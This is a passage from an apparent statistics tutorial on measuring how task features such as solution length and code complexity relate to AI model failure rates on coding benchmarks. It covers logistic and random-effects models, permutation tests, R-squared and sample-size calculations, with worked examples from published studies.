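A straight line can predict failure rates below 0 or above 1. The line fitted to the ten tasks predicts a failure rate of 1.06 for a 100-line solution. A constant slope also describes failure rates near those limits poorly. Suppose a feature multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7. A task with a failure rate of 0.50 then goes up to 0.73, a rise of 23 points, but one that starts at 0.90 goes up only to 0.96. A single slope averages over these differences, so it depends on how many of a benchmark's tasks have failure rates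 near 0 or 1.

The usual standard errors also assume that the points scatter equally around the whole line, but failure rates scatter less near 0 and 1 because they can't go beyond those limits. With plenty of tasks, the p-value for a zero slope still works reasonably well, because if the feature and the failure rate are completely unrelated, the scatter is the same at every value of the feature. The slope itself and its confidence interval are less trustworthy.

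Logistic regression keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Fitted to the ten tasks, it predicts a failure rate of 0.99 for a 100-line solution. But it doesn't protect against outliers, as the drop from 1.7 to 1.1 showed. Its p-value can also be misleading. Software usually reports the p-value from the Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error. Here that p-value is 0.10, while the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the feature, gives 0.003. The two differ so much because all six models failed the longest task, which makes the data compatible with a far steeper curve as well, and the Wald test handles such lopsided uncertainty badly.

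Neither p-value is reliable, because both tests count attempts instead of tasks. On BCB-Hard, the two variances used to calculate reliability imply that a plain logistic regression would underestimate standard errors by a factor of √(4.56/1.20), or about 1.9. We calculate that a feature unrelated to failure would then appear significant about 31% of the time.

One solution is to add a random effect for each task:

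log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × lines + *u*.

Here *u* has one value per task, shared by all six AI models, and represents the part of the task's difficulty that its length doesn't capture. The regression treats these values as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread. If tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty, the spread is large and the standard error of *b* depends mainly on the number of tasks. The analyst can also add a term for each AI model, since some are better than others.

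A beta-binomial model does a similar job using only the number of failures per task. It assumes that each task has its own probability of failure, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The average follows the logistic curve. With *m* models, the variance of the number of failures is

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. The last factor is the same correction that appeared in the effective sample size. With six models and a *ρ* of 0.56, as on BCB-Hard, it is 3.8. A beta distribution can also pile up at both ends, which suits a benchmark where all six models fail half the tasks. The odds ratios from the two models are not directly comparable. The random-effects model describes the change for a task with a given *u*, whereas the beta-binomial describes the change in the average, which is usually smaller.

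Neither model can make up for having only ten tasks. In the invented data, the failure counts of the nine shorter tasks vary slightly less than expected from independent chance, so there is no sign of a task effect to estimate. With so few tasks, a method that shuffles whole tasks is a better choice.

### A study that used both methods

In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) ran a Spearman analysis and a logistic regression on the same data. They had two code models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama-7b, predict what each of 300 short Python functions would return for a given input. They measured four features of the code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, nesting depth counts how many loops and conditions sit inside one another, branching factor counts decision points, and Halstead volume reflects the number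 and variety of symbols.

Each model answered once per function, and the researchers analyzed the models separately. A plain logistic regression is appropriate because no analysis includes repeated results for the same function.

The Spearman correlations between the features and a correct answer were between -0.35 and -0.43 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and between -0.33 and -0.40 for CodeLlama. These are stronger than they look, because an outcome with only two values has many ties, which lower the maximum possible correlation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 235 functions right and 65 wrong, so an untied feature could reach at most 0.71 in either direction. For CodeLlama, with 211 right and 89 wrong, the limit is 0.79. The strongest correlations are about 60% of the maximum for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 51% for CodeLlama.

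The logistic regression included all four features. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, each extra unit of cyclomatic complexity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.76. This odds ratio is easier to use than a correlation because it describes a change in performance. But it assumes the other three features are held constant, and cyclomatic complexity rarely rises without branching factor because the two largely count the same decision points. The researchers warn against reading the coefficients as a ranking of the features.

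The Spearman correlations and the regression both indicate that complex functions are harder for these models. Complexity may not be the reason, though, because the functions come from five sources, and all the high-complexity ones come from LeetCode or BigCodeBench-Hard, which may be difficult for other reasons.

Researchers can also code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 and apply the Pearson formula, which gives a point-biserial correlation. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, used it to relate nine code metrics to the success of ten models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and success at predicting a function's output was -0.59. Liu and colleagues wanted two clearly separate groups of problems, so they chose those that were low or high on most of the nine metrics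 and left out those in between. This tends to make correlations stronger than they would be across ordinary code.

### Computing the p-value when tasks are few

The standard p-value for a Spearman correlation comes from the formula

*t* = *r*ₛ × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*ₛ²)),

where *r*ₛ is the Spearman correlation. Software compares the result with the t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. For the ten tasks, *t* is 0.82 and the p-value 0.44.

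The t formula is an approximation. For the five-task example at the start, it gives a p-value of 0.037 instead of the exact 0.083, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly report a significant result. With a perfect ordering, the formula divides by zero and software reports a p-value of 0, although the exact value with five tasks is 0.017.

The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library, gives a very cautious limit for the p-value from its Spearman function, calling it "only accurate for very large samples (>500 observations)". *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) reports simulations with pairs of unrelated, normally distributed variables. With ten observations, the t formula produced false positives 5.0% of the time, matching the threshold of 0.05. In SciPy's example with six observations, the function gives a p-value of 0.072,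 while the exact calculation gives 0.103.

Heavy ties can make a sample behave as if it were much smaller. Suppose all six models fail nine of ten tasks and some pass the tenth. If that easy task has the shortest solution, the t formula gives a p-value of 0.12. But the easy task could fall in only ten places in the ranking by length, and the two ends are equally extreme, so the exact p-value is 2/10, or 0.20, and no feature could reach significance on these tasks.

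A permutation test avoids the approximation. It works like this:

1. Compute the correlation between the feature and the failure rate.
2. Keep the feature values in place and shuffle the failure rates among the tasks. Each task's failure rate moves as a unit, however many attempts it summarizes.
3. Compute the correlation again for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999, or go through every possible order if there are few tasks.
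5. Count the shuffled correlations at least as far from zero as the real one. With random shuffles, add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. With a complete list of orders, which already includes the real one, divide the count by the length of the list.

The test works for any measure, including the Pearson correlation. For the ten tasks, a shuffled Pearson correlation can reach 0.71 only if the task with six failures is matched with the 90-line solution, which happens in one shuffle out of ten. In slightly fewer than half of those shuffles, the other nine tasks are arranged favourably enough for the correlation to reach 0.71. The p-value is therefore about 0.045, more than twice the 0.02 from the t formula. The evidence is weak because nearly all of it comes from the task with the longest solution also having the most failures, which would happen by chance one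 time in ten.

Shuffling is also limited because it tests whether the feature and the failure rate are independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose tasks with short solutions all have middling failure rates, while those with long solutions are either very easy or very hard. Solution length and failure rate can then have zero correlation without being independent. Yu and Hutson simulated such relations. In the worst case they tried, both the t formula and ordinary shuffling gave false positives about 9% to 10% of the time instead of 5%, and larger samples did not help. They correct this by dividing each correlation, real or shuffled, by an estimate of its variability. This kept the false positive rate near 5% in every scenario, even with ten observations.

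In a real example from 18 breast cancer samples, two genes had a Spearman correlation of 0.41. The t formula gave a p-value of 0.047, ordinary shuffling 0.033 and the adjusted test 0.081. The full data set of roughly 1,200 samples showed no evidence of a positive correlation. This fits the adjusted result, but it is a single case, and the 18 samples came from one rare type of tumour that could differ from the rest. Ordinary shuffling is good enough for most benchmark questions, as long as the analyst remembers that a significant result shows dependence, which may not be a trend.

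### What simulations show about the two correlations

Whether Pearson or Spearman correlation detects a relation better depends on the distribution of the data as well as the shape of the relation. *Myths about linear and monotonic associations* gives examples of curved relations that Pearson detects better and linear ones that Spearman detects better. It therefore rejects the rule, often taught in statistics courses, of using Pearson for straight-line relations and Spearman for other relations that consistently rise or fall.

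De Winter and colleagues compared the stability of the Pearson and Spearman correlations by drawing 100,000 random samples at each of 25 sample sizes from 5 to 1,000. With normally distributed data and a true correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation was only 0.7% larger than that of the Pearson correlation. The gap grew to 18% when the true correlation was 0.8. With strongly skewed data and a true correlation of 0.4, the Pearson correlation was less stable, varying 26% more than the Spearman correlation in samples of about 200.

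They also added one stray point to a sample of 200. Depending on where the point fell, the Pearson correlation moved from 0.231 to between 0.100 and 0.312, and the Spearman correlation moved from 0.222 to between 0.204 and 0.233. A single odd task can therefore distort a correlation on a benchmark the size of BCB-Hard.

Of the real data sets De Winter and colleagues used, their questionnaire on driving errors is the closest to benchmark results, because most drivers answered "never" to most questions, much as most models pass most MBPP tasks. The researchers treated 9,077 drivers as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 200. Across these samples, the Pearson correlation varied 18% more on average than the Spearman correlation. The sample Spearman correlation was also closer to the population's Pearson correlation than the sample Pearson correlation was. De Winter and colleagues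 recommend Pearson when extreme values are rare and outliers unlikely, and Spearman otherwise. They add that the choice matters much less than the sample size.

Bishara and Hittner compared 12 methods in *Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (2012). With 20 or more observations, the best approach was usually to convert each variable's ranks to the values expected from a normal distribution and then compute a Pearson correlation. With 10 or fewer observations and extremely non-normal data, the permutation test was often best. In *Normrank Correlations for Testing Associations and for Use in Latent Variable Models* (2024), Wright found that the same conversion detected relations more often than either standard coefficient when the data had lighter tails than a normal distribution.

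It is not clear how far these results apply to failure rates. Converting ranks cannot give MBPP's failure rates a normal shape, because the 318 tied tasks would still have the same value. *Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* also points out that earlier simulations, including Bishara and Hittner's, did not test data that are both skewed and bounded, as failure rates are. An analyst can test whether the results apply by simulating data with the benchmark's actual tied groups.

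For a single feature on an ordinary benchmark, the Spearman correlation with a permutation test is a sensible default. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also uses Spearman correlation to compare models' scores on different benchmarks, because it expects the relations to be non-linear as benchmarks saturate. A logistic model with a task effect is more useful for predicting failure rates on new tasks, because a rank correlation can't produce a prediction.

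### When two methods disagree

When the methods disagree, a plot of the tasks usually shows why. If the Pearson correlation is much larger than the Spearman correlation, as in the ten-task example, the likely cause is a few tasks with extreme feature values. If the Spearman correlation is much larger, the relation may be steep at first and then level off. If a plain logistic regression gives a far smaller p-value than either correlation, it probably treats each attempt, rather than each task, as a separate observation.

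The four-benchmark study has a disagreement of this kind on BCB-Hard. Sharifloo and colleagues describe the Spearman correlations as weak and not significant, but the R-squared of 0.14 to 0.15 for solution length and nesting depth corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.38, which most analysts would not call weak. A few very long solutions could produce this pattern. The paper doesn't give the Spearman values, so readers would need to check the released task-level data.

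Methods can also disagree because they test different hypotheses. Esfahani and colleagues asked the same two models questions about the purpose and workings of 60 functions, 20 each of low, medium and high complexity. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered 20, 18 and 15 correctly, and CodeLlama 18, 16 and 12. They used a chi-square test, which checks whether accuracy differs between the three groups but ignores their order, so it would give the same result if the medium functions had been the hardest. The p-values were 0.046 and 0.074, so only DeepSeek-Coder-V2's result was significant at the 0.05 level. We ran a standard test for a steady trend on the same counts and got p-values of about 0.014 and 0.025.

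The trend test fits the researchers' question better, since they expected accuracy to fall as complexity rose. But if an analyst switched to it after the chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.074, the trend test's 0.025 would overstate the evidence. The analyst would have had no reason to switch if the chi-square test had given 0.02, so this procedure allows two opportunities for a significant result to arise by chance. The same problem occurs when an analyst takes logarithms, drops an outlier or changes from Spearman to Pearson after seeing the first result.

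Choosing a one-sided test can bring a correlation's p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. The SciPy tutorial *Spearman correlation coefficient* analyzes seven liver samples with a correlation of 0.7. The two-sided p-value is 0.080. Counting only positive correlations as extreme halves it to 0.040, which is legitimate only if the analyst had reason to predict a positive correlation before the experiment.

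The analyst should therefore choose the main method before looking at how the feature relates to failure. They can first examine the feature on its own, notice that one solution has 90 lines when the rest have 18 or fewer, and decide to use ranks. They can also count the ties in the failure rates and work out the ceiling. Neither step shows whether the models failed the tasks with long solutions, so neither can bias the choice toward a significant result. If a second method later disagrees, the analyst should still report the planned result as the main one, give the other beside it and name the tasks that cause the difference.

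## What R-squared measures and why it is often small

The highest R-squared in the four-benchmark study is 0.32, so even the best of the six features left about two thirds of the variation in failure rates unexplained. A feature can matter even when R-squared is low, because R-squared also depends on the number of tasks, the number of features in the regression and how widely the tasks differ.

### From prediction errors to R-squared

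In the invented table at the start, the five tasks had 0, 2, 1, 4 and 5 models fail, an average of 2.4. Someone who knew nothing else about the tasks would do best to guess 2.4 for every task. Linear regression on solution length gives a different prediction for each task.

| Task | Lines | Models that failed | Squared error of guessing 2.4 | Prediction from length | Squared error of that prediction |
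|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5.76 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | 2.56 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 6.76 | 5.34 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 17.20 | | 3.17 |

The total of 17.20 is called the total variation, and the 3.17 that remains after using length is the unexplained variation. The definition is

R-squared = 1 − unexplained variation / total variation,

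which here is 1 − 3.17/17.20, or 0.82. Using failure rates instead of counts would divide both totals by 36 and leave the result unchanged.

With a single feature, R-squared is also the square of the Pearson correlation, *r*. The fitted line reduces the squared error by (Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*))² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)². Dividing that by the total variation, Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², gives the formula for *r*². For these five tasks, *r* is about 0.90 and *r*² is about 0.82.

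R-squared can't be negative on the data used for fitting, because the regression could have chosen a flat line at the average. On new tasks, its predictions can be less accurate than predicting the average for every task, and R-squared is then negative.

R-squared uses squared errors, so it makes the improvement in predictions look larger than it is. LiveCodeBench failure rates have a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, which we calculated from the published counts. The best feature has an R-squared of 0.32, so the typical error when predicting from it is √(1 − 0.32) = 0.82 times the standard deviation, or about 31 points. Using that feature therefore reduces the typical error in predicting one task's failure rate by about 7 points.

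Benchmark failures usually have several causes, which also keeps R-squared low for any one feature. If ten unrelated properties contributed equally to difficulty, each could explain at most a tenth of the variation, even if failure rates were measured perfectly. Among the 76 BCB-Hard tasks that all six models failed, Sharifloo and colleagues found formatting mistakes in 32 and mishandled edge cases in 27. A short solution can have a strict output format, so solution length is unlikely to account for all of these failures.

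### How much R-squared chance alone produces

A feature that has nothing to do with failure will still have an R-squared above zero, because a sample correlation is almost never exactly zero. If an analyst shuffles the failure rates among *n* tasks and fits *k* features, the average R-squared over all possible shuffles is

*k* / (*n* − 1).

With 22 tasks, there are 21 independent deviations from the average failure rate, since the last one follows from the rest. Each feature gives the regression another way to match these deviations, and 21 features would match them perfectly. A feature unrelated to failure captures 1/21 of the variation on average. This holds for any set of failure rates, however skewed or tied, as long as no feature duplicates the others.

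| Tasks | Average R-squared, one unrelated feature | Average R-squared, six unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 148 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

Individual samples vary widely around these averages. With 22 tasks and six unrelated features, an R-squared of 0.50 would not be significant at the 0.05 level in the standard F test for the whole regression.

Adjusted R-squared corrects for this. It divides the unexplained variation by *n* − *k* − 1 and the total variation by *n* − 1 before comparing them:

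adjusted R-squared = 1 − (1 − R-squared) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1).

If R-squared is exactly at its chance level, the adjusted value is zero. With 22 tasks and six features, an R-squared of 0.35 gives an adjusted value of 1 − 0.65 × 21/15, or 0.09. With one feature and an R-squared of 0.15, the adjusted value is 0.11 for 22 tasks and 0.14 for 148 tasks.

The adjusted value can be negative, which means the features did worse than unrelated ones do on average. The adjustment removes only the average contribution of chance, so the value is still too high in a sample where chance contributed more than that. The adjustment also counts only the features in the final regression, so an analyst who tries 30 features and reports the best one with *k* = 1 gets almost no correction.

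Sharifloo and colleagues related failure to each feature separately, so *k* is 1 for their results. On LiveCodeBench, with 175 tasks, the adjustment lowers R-squared only slightly, from 0.32 to about 0.316.

### Why a wider range of tasks raises R-squared

METR's research shows how much R-squared can depend on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues related each task's success rate, averaged across all their models, to the logarithm of the time people need for it, R-squared was about 0.80. That is far higher than any R-squared in the four-benchmark study, but the tasks were also far more varied. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, they included 66 SWAA tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, 97 HCAST tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 RE-Bench tasks that take eight hours or more.

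In *How to game the METR plot*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, shash42 (2025) objected that the straight line fitted well only because of the very short tasks. One commenter had an AI model rerun METR's published analysis without those tasks.

| Tasks included | Change in success rate per doubling of human time | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | -7.2 points | 0.83 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | -7.6 points | 0.51 |
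| HCAST only | -7.7 points | 0.48 |

Leaving out the short tasks greatly reduced R-squared but hardly changed the slope. The Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, also weakened, from -0.90 to -0.71, so the shape of the line wasn't responsible for the drop in R-squared.

In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher explained the drop with an extreme case. If every task took people 47 minutes, models would still do better on some tasks than on others. Human time couldn't account for any of that difference, so R-squared would be zero.

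The general formula for one feature is

R-squared = *b*² × *V*ₓ / (*b*² × *V*ₓ + *s*²),

where *b* is the slope, *V*ₓ is the variance of the feature and *s*² is the variance of the failure rates around the line. A feature can have the same slope and the same scatter on two sets of tasks, but a higher R-squared on the more varied set. If R-squared is 0.83, the explained part is 0.83/0.17, or 4.9 times the unexplained part. Halving the spread of the feature divides this ratio by four, to 1.2, and R-squared falls to 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. That is close to the 0.51 in the rerun, so a narrower range could plausibly account for most of the drop.

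The METR researcher argued that the short tasks made the test fairer. If human time were unrelated to success, models would have failed short tasks as often as long ones, and adding the short tasks would have lowered R-squared. METR had built SWAA partly to make a real trend visible. METR (2026) also calls the error bars without SWAA "super wide" in a note on the limits of its method.

Adding SWAA, a separate collection of short tasks, could also create a high R-squared. Its tasks might be easy because they are a different kind of task, in which case the line would mostly connect two clusters. The HCAST results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because within that collection alone, success falls by about as much per doubling of task length as it does across the whole suite.

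For many readers, though, the narrower range matters more. shash42's main complaint was that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. According to the fitted line, average success falls by about 85 points between four seconds and four hours, but by only about 15 between one hour and four hours. Length is therefore little help in predicting success among tasks of one to four hours, and the R-squared of 0.83 doesn't show how little it helps.

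Extending the range of task lengths helps only while the success rate is still changing. shash42 asked whether adding longer tasks that every model fails would keep flattening the line. It would, because the success rate can't fall below zero.

Most benchmarks have a much narrower range than METR's suite, sometimes deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) reports that tasks in BCB-Hard had to use more than two software libraries, have a solution longer than the average of 426 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and have a solve rate below 50% across the models the benchmark's makers had evaluated. The makers therefore selected tasks by solution length and solve rate, the two variables that Sharifloo and colleagues later correlated. Removing tasks with short solutions reduces the variation in length,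 and removing easier tasks reduces the variation in failure left to explain. R-squared for solution length is therefore likely to be lower on BCB-Hard than on the full benchmark of 1,140 tasks, even if length matters equally for both.

The opposite selection raises R-squared, as when Liu and colleagues kept only problems with very low or very high complexity. Both results are correct, but each applies only to tasks with a similar spread in the feature. An analyst should therefore report the feature's standard deviation next to R-squared. Slopes depend less on the range, so they are easier to compare between two benchmarks.

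R-squared can be low for reasons other than a narrow range. METR mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs, and the note's author doesn't know why it doesn't correlate with success.

### A large effect can leave most variation unexplained

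The slope and R-squared measure different things, so a feature can have a steep slope and a low R-squared if many other factors also make tasks hard.

People often misjudge the slope of a regression line on a plot. shash42 expected the best line through METR's longer tasks to be almost vertical. A commenter pointed out that regression minimizes the vertical distances between the points and the line, whereas people tend to imagine a line close to the points in every direction. Minimizing the horizontal distances instead gives a line whose slope is the regression slope *b* divided by R-squared. With an R-squared of 0.51, that line is about twice as steep as the regression line.

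A small R-squared can also matter when many cases are added together. The psychologist Robert Abelson illustrated this with baseball in 1985. Suppose batters get a hit in 27% of their turns on average, and the standard deviation between players is 2.5 percentage points. Skill then accounts for 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.3%, of the variation in whether a single turn produces a hit. But teams pay a great deal for good batters, because each has hundreds of turns in a season. By the Spearman-Brown formula, skill accounts for about 61% of the variation in players' averages over 500 turns.

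Benchmark tasks can add up in the same way. Suppose a feature has an R-squared of only 0.05, and failure rates vary as much as on LiveCodeBench. Knowing the feature reduces the typical error in predicting a single task's failure rate from 38 points to 37, which is too little to be useful. But a difference of one standard deviation in the feature goes with a difference of √0.05 × 38, or about 8 points, in the expected failure rate. If two sets of 500 tasks differed by one standard deviation in their average feature value, the 8-point gap in failure rate would have a standard error of only about 2 points. So a feature that can't identify which tasks a model will fail could still help to explain why one benchmark is harder than another.

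Abelson's argument applies to a small R-squared only if the effect works in the same direction each time and the other influences average out. Many turns at bat reveal a player's skill because the luck in each turn is independent. But if longer tasks have slightly more faulty tests, adding tasks doesn't remove that bias. An analyst would measure the 8 points more precisely and still be wrong about their cause. This risk is greater for a weak correlation because a minor flaw in the benchmark can produce all of it.

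The importance of a low R-squared also depends on how many tasks a decision covers. An effect that becomes visible only over 500 tasks does not help a developer predict whether a model will complete one particular task. For this purpose, a low R-squared correctly indicates that the feature is a poor guide.

### Significant results that explain little

Xue and colleagues found a significant correlation that explains very little. They collected the written reasoning of six AI models on 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, 14 of them from the hard subset. Human raters judged the completeness of each piece of reasoning, which is the share of the task's requirements that it addressed. The Spearman correlation between completeness and failure was -0.219 on the 14 hard tasks, which the researchers call small but statistically significant, and -0.096 on the other 86.

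Squaring a Spearman correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that the relationship accounts for. That share is 4.8% on the hard tasks and 0.9% on the others. Xue and colleagues nevertheless write that the probability of failure "increases substantially" as reasoning becomes less complete.

The p-values depend on what counts as an observation. Six models produced 84 pieces of reasoning on the hard tasks and 516 on the others. If each piece counts as an observation, the t formula gives p-values of about 0.045 for the correlation of -0.219 on the hard tasks and 0.03 for the correlation of -0.096 on the others. The weaker correlation has the smaller p-value because it is based on about six times as much data. If each task counts as one observation instead, the p-values are about 0.45 and 0.38, and neither correlation is significant.

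Each model writes its own reasoning, so the completeness score can vary within a task and isn't a task feature. Counting each piece separately is therefore less of an error than it would be for solution length. But the six results on one task are still related, so the right p-values are probably between these extremes.

The narrow range of completeness scores also keeps the correlations low. Four of the six models had average completeness scores between 0.958 and 0.994, where 1 is the maximum, so there was little variation to relate to failure. The data don't clearly support Xue and colleagues' conclusion that complete reasoning matters more when tasks are difficult. They base it on the stronger correlation on hard tasks, but when we compared the two correlations directly, treating every piece of reasoning as independent, the p-value for the difference was about 0.29.

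### Checking a published R-squared against its p-value

A reader can check whether a published R-squared, p-value and sample size fit together. For a regression with one feature, the test statistic is

F = (*n* − 2) × R-squared / (1 − R-squared).

The F statistic is the explained variation divided by the unexplained variation per remaining degree of freedom. There are *n* − 2 remaining degrees of freedom because the regression estimates a slope and an intercept. A spreadsheet or statistics package converts F into a p-value using the F distribution with 1 and *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. F is also the square of the *t* statistic from the usual test of the slope.

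The ten-task example from the discussion of correlation methods passes the check. Its Pearson correlation of 0.71 gives an R-squared of 0.506, so F is 8 × 0.506/0.494, or 8.2. The resulting p-value is 0.02, which matches the value reported there.

The same formula gives the R-squared at which a result becomes significant. We calculated this threshold for each benchmark in the four-benchmark study, assuming that the regression included every task.

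| Benchmark | Tasks | R-squared needed for p = 0.05 | Reported R-squared | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.024 | Consistently low | Not significant |
| MBPP | 378 | 0.010 | Consistently low | Not significant |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 0.022 | Up to 0.32 | Below 0.000001 |
| BCB-Hard | 148 | 0.026 | About 0.14 to 0.15 | About 0.07 to 0.09 |

The R-squared values and p-values reported for BCB-Hard are inconsistent with each other. With 148 tasks, an R-squared of 0.14 gives an F of 146 × 0.14/0.86, or 23.8, and a p-value of about one in 360,000. An R-squared of 0.15 gives an F of 25.8 and a p-value of about one in 860,000. The reported p-values are tens of thousands of times larger.

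By our arithmetic, they would fit a regression on about 20 to 25 tasks. With 22 tasks, an R-squared of 0.15 gives a p-value of 0.075, and 0.14 gives 0.086. The paper doesn't state how many tasks entered the regression, and there are several possible explanations:

- The researchers may have used only part of BCB-Hard in this analysis, or grouped the tasks and fitted the line to 20 to 25 averages.
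- The reported values may be correlations that nobody squared. A correlation of 0.15 over 148 tasks has a p-value of 0.069, and one of 0.14 has a p-value of 0.090, which matches the reported range almost exactly. But a correlation of 0.32 over LiveCodeBench's 175 tasks would have a p-value of about 0.000016, which is larger than the paper reports. The slip would have to affect one benchmark and not the other.
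- The p-values may come from a different test, such as one that allows for unequal scatter around the line. Its standard errors would have to be nearly three times the usual ones.
- The paper may contain a copying or rounding error.

Two other explanations are easier to rule out. If all six features together produced the R-squared of 0.15, the p-value over 148 tasks would still be below 0.001. If each p-value were multiplied by 24 to correct for 24 tests, it would still be below 0.0001.

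If the full set of 148 tasks gave an R-squared of 0.15, the evidence of a relation on BCB-Hard would be strong, and "borderline" would be the wrong word. If 22 tasks gave that value, the evidence would be weak and the estimate very uncertain. If the reported values are unsquared correlations, solution length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in failure. That would also remove the conflict between the regression and the weak Spearman correlations on the same benchmark.

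Sharifloo and colleagues state that their data and analysis scripts are in a public GitHub repository named FailureBench. Rerunning the regression for solution length on BCB-Hard and printing the number of rows, the correlation, its square and the p-value should show which explanation is correct. Until someone does this, the BCB-Hard R-squared is not a reliable estimate of how much complexity matters there.

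The check can expose an inconsistency, but a result that passes may still be wrong. The LiveCodeBench figures are consistent with 175 tasks, but they would also be consistent with any number above about 65, because an R-squared of 0.32 would then have a p-value below 0.000001.

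## What a few dozen tasks can detect

The BCB-Hard regression's R-squared of 0.14 to 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. If the regression did use only about 22 tasks, the true correlation could be very different, and a confidence interval would show by how much.

### A confidence interval for a correlation

Most confidence intervals start at the estimate and go about two standard errors in each direction. This works badly for correlations, because they can't go above 1. If the true correlation is 0.8, a sample value can fall far below it but only a little above it. Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert the correlation to a scale without limits, where the spread is nearly symmetrical and depends almost entirely on the number of observations. For a correlation *r* of 0.38 and *n* = 22 tasks, it works like this:

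1. Convert the correlation to *z* = ½ × log((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), using the natural logarithm. Here *z* is ½ × log(1.38/0.62), or 0.400.
2. Compute the standard error of *z*, which is 1 / √(*n* − 3). Here it is 1/√19, or 0.229.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This gives 0.400 ± 0.450, or -0.050 to 0.850.
4. Convert both ends back with *r* = (*e*²ᶻ − 1) / (*e*²ᶻ + 1). The 95% interval runs from -0.05 to 0.69.

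This interval ranges from no relation between the feature and failure, or a slightly negative one, to a relation that accounts for almost half of the variation in failure rates. Over all 148 BCB-Hard tasks, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.23 to 0.51. Here *n* is the number of tasks, not attempts.

The method assumes that both variables are normally distributed, but failure rates are not. It is also an approximation that is less accurate with few observations. The documentation for *prec_cor*, a sample-size function in the R package presize, recommends its Pearson calculation only for 25 or more observations, so an interval from 22 tasks is a rough guide. For Spearman correlations, *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes a slightly larger standard error, √((1 + *r*²/2) / (*n* − 3)). With it,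 the interval above would run from -0.07 to 0.70.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks. We calculate that for a correlation near 0.2, an interval with a total width of 0.4 needs about 90 tasks, and one with a total width of 0.2 needs about 360.

### The smallest correlation that can be significant

The number of tasks also determines how strong a correlation must be to reach significance. Lakens calls this threshold the minimal statistically detectable effect in *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online textbook. For a correlation, it is *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2), where *n* is the number of tasks and *t* is the critical value of the t distribution (2.10 for 20 tasks).

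| Tasks | Smallest observed correlation that reaches p = 0.05 | True correlation that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 378 (all of MBPP) | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The last column concerns power, the probability that a test reaches significance when a relation of a stated size exists. Its values are higher than those in the middle column because sample correlations scatter around the true one. If the true correlation is 0.44, roughly half of samples of 20 tasks will show a weaker one and miss significance, so power is only about 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, although Lakens points out that this convention has no solid justification.

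An analyst who is still planning a benchmark can calculate how many tasks it needs. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the number is about

((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3,

where *z* is the true correlation on Fisher's scale.

| True correlation | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

The number of tasks needed to detect a correlation is roughly 8 divided by the squared correlation, according to a shortcut in *Table of sample sizes required* from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. That works out to 89 tasks for a correlation of 0.3 and 200 for 0.2.

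These numbers apply to correlations with measured failure rates, which are weaker than correlations with the true rates because of noise. If a feature has a correlation of 0.2 with the true rates, detecting that correlation at the reliability we calculated for BCB-Hard would take about 220 tasks with six models and about 350 with one.

Correlations of this size are realistic for a single feature. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reports a correlation of 0.38 for edit size, and with 30 tasks an analyst would have only about a 55% chance of detecting a correlation that large.

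### Twenty programming projects

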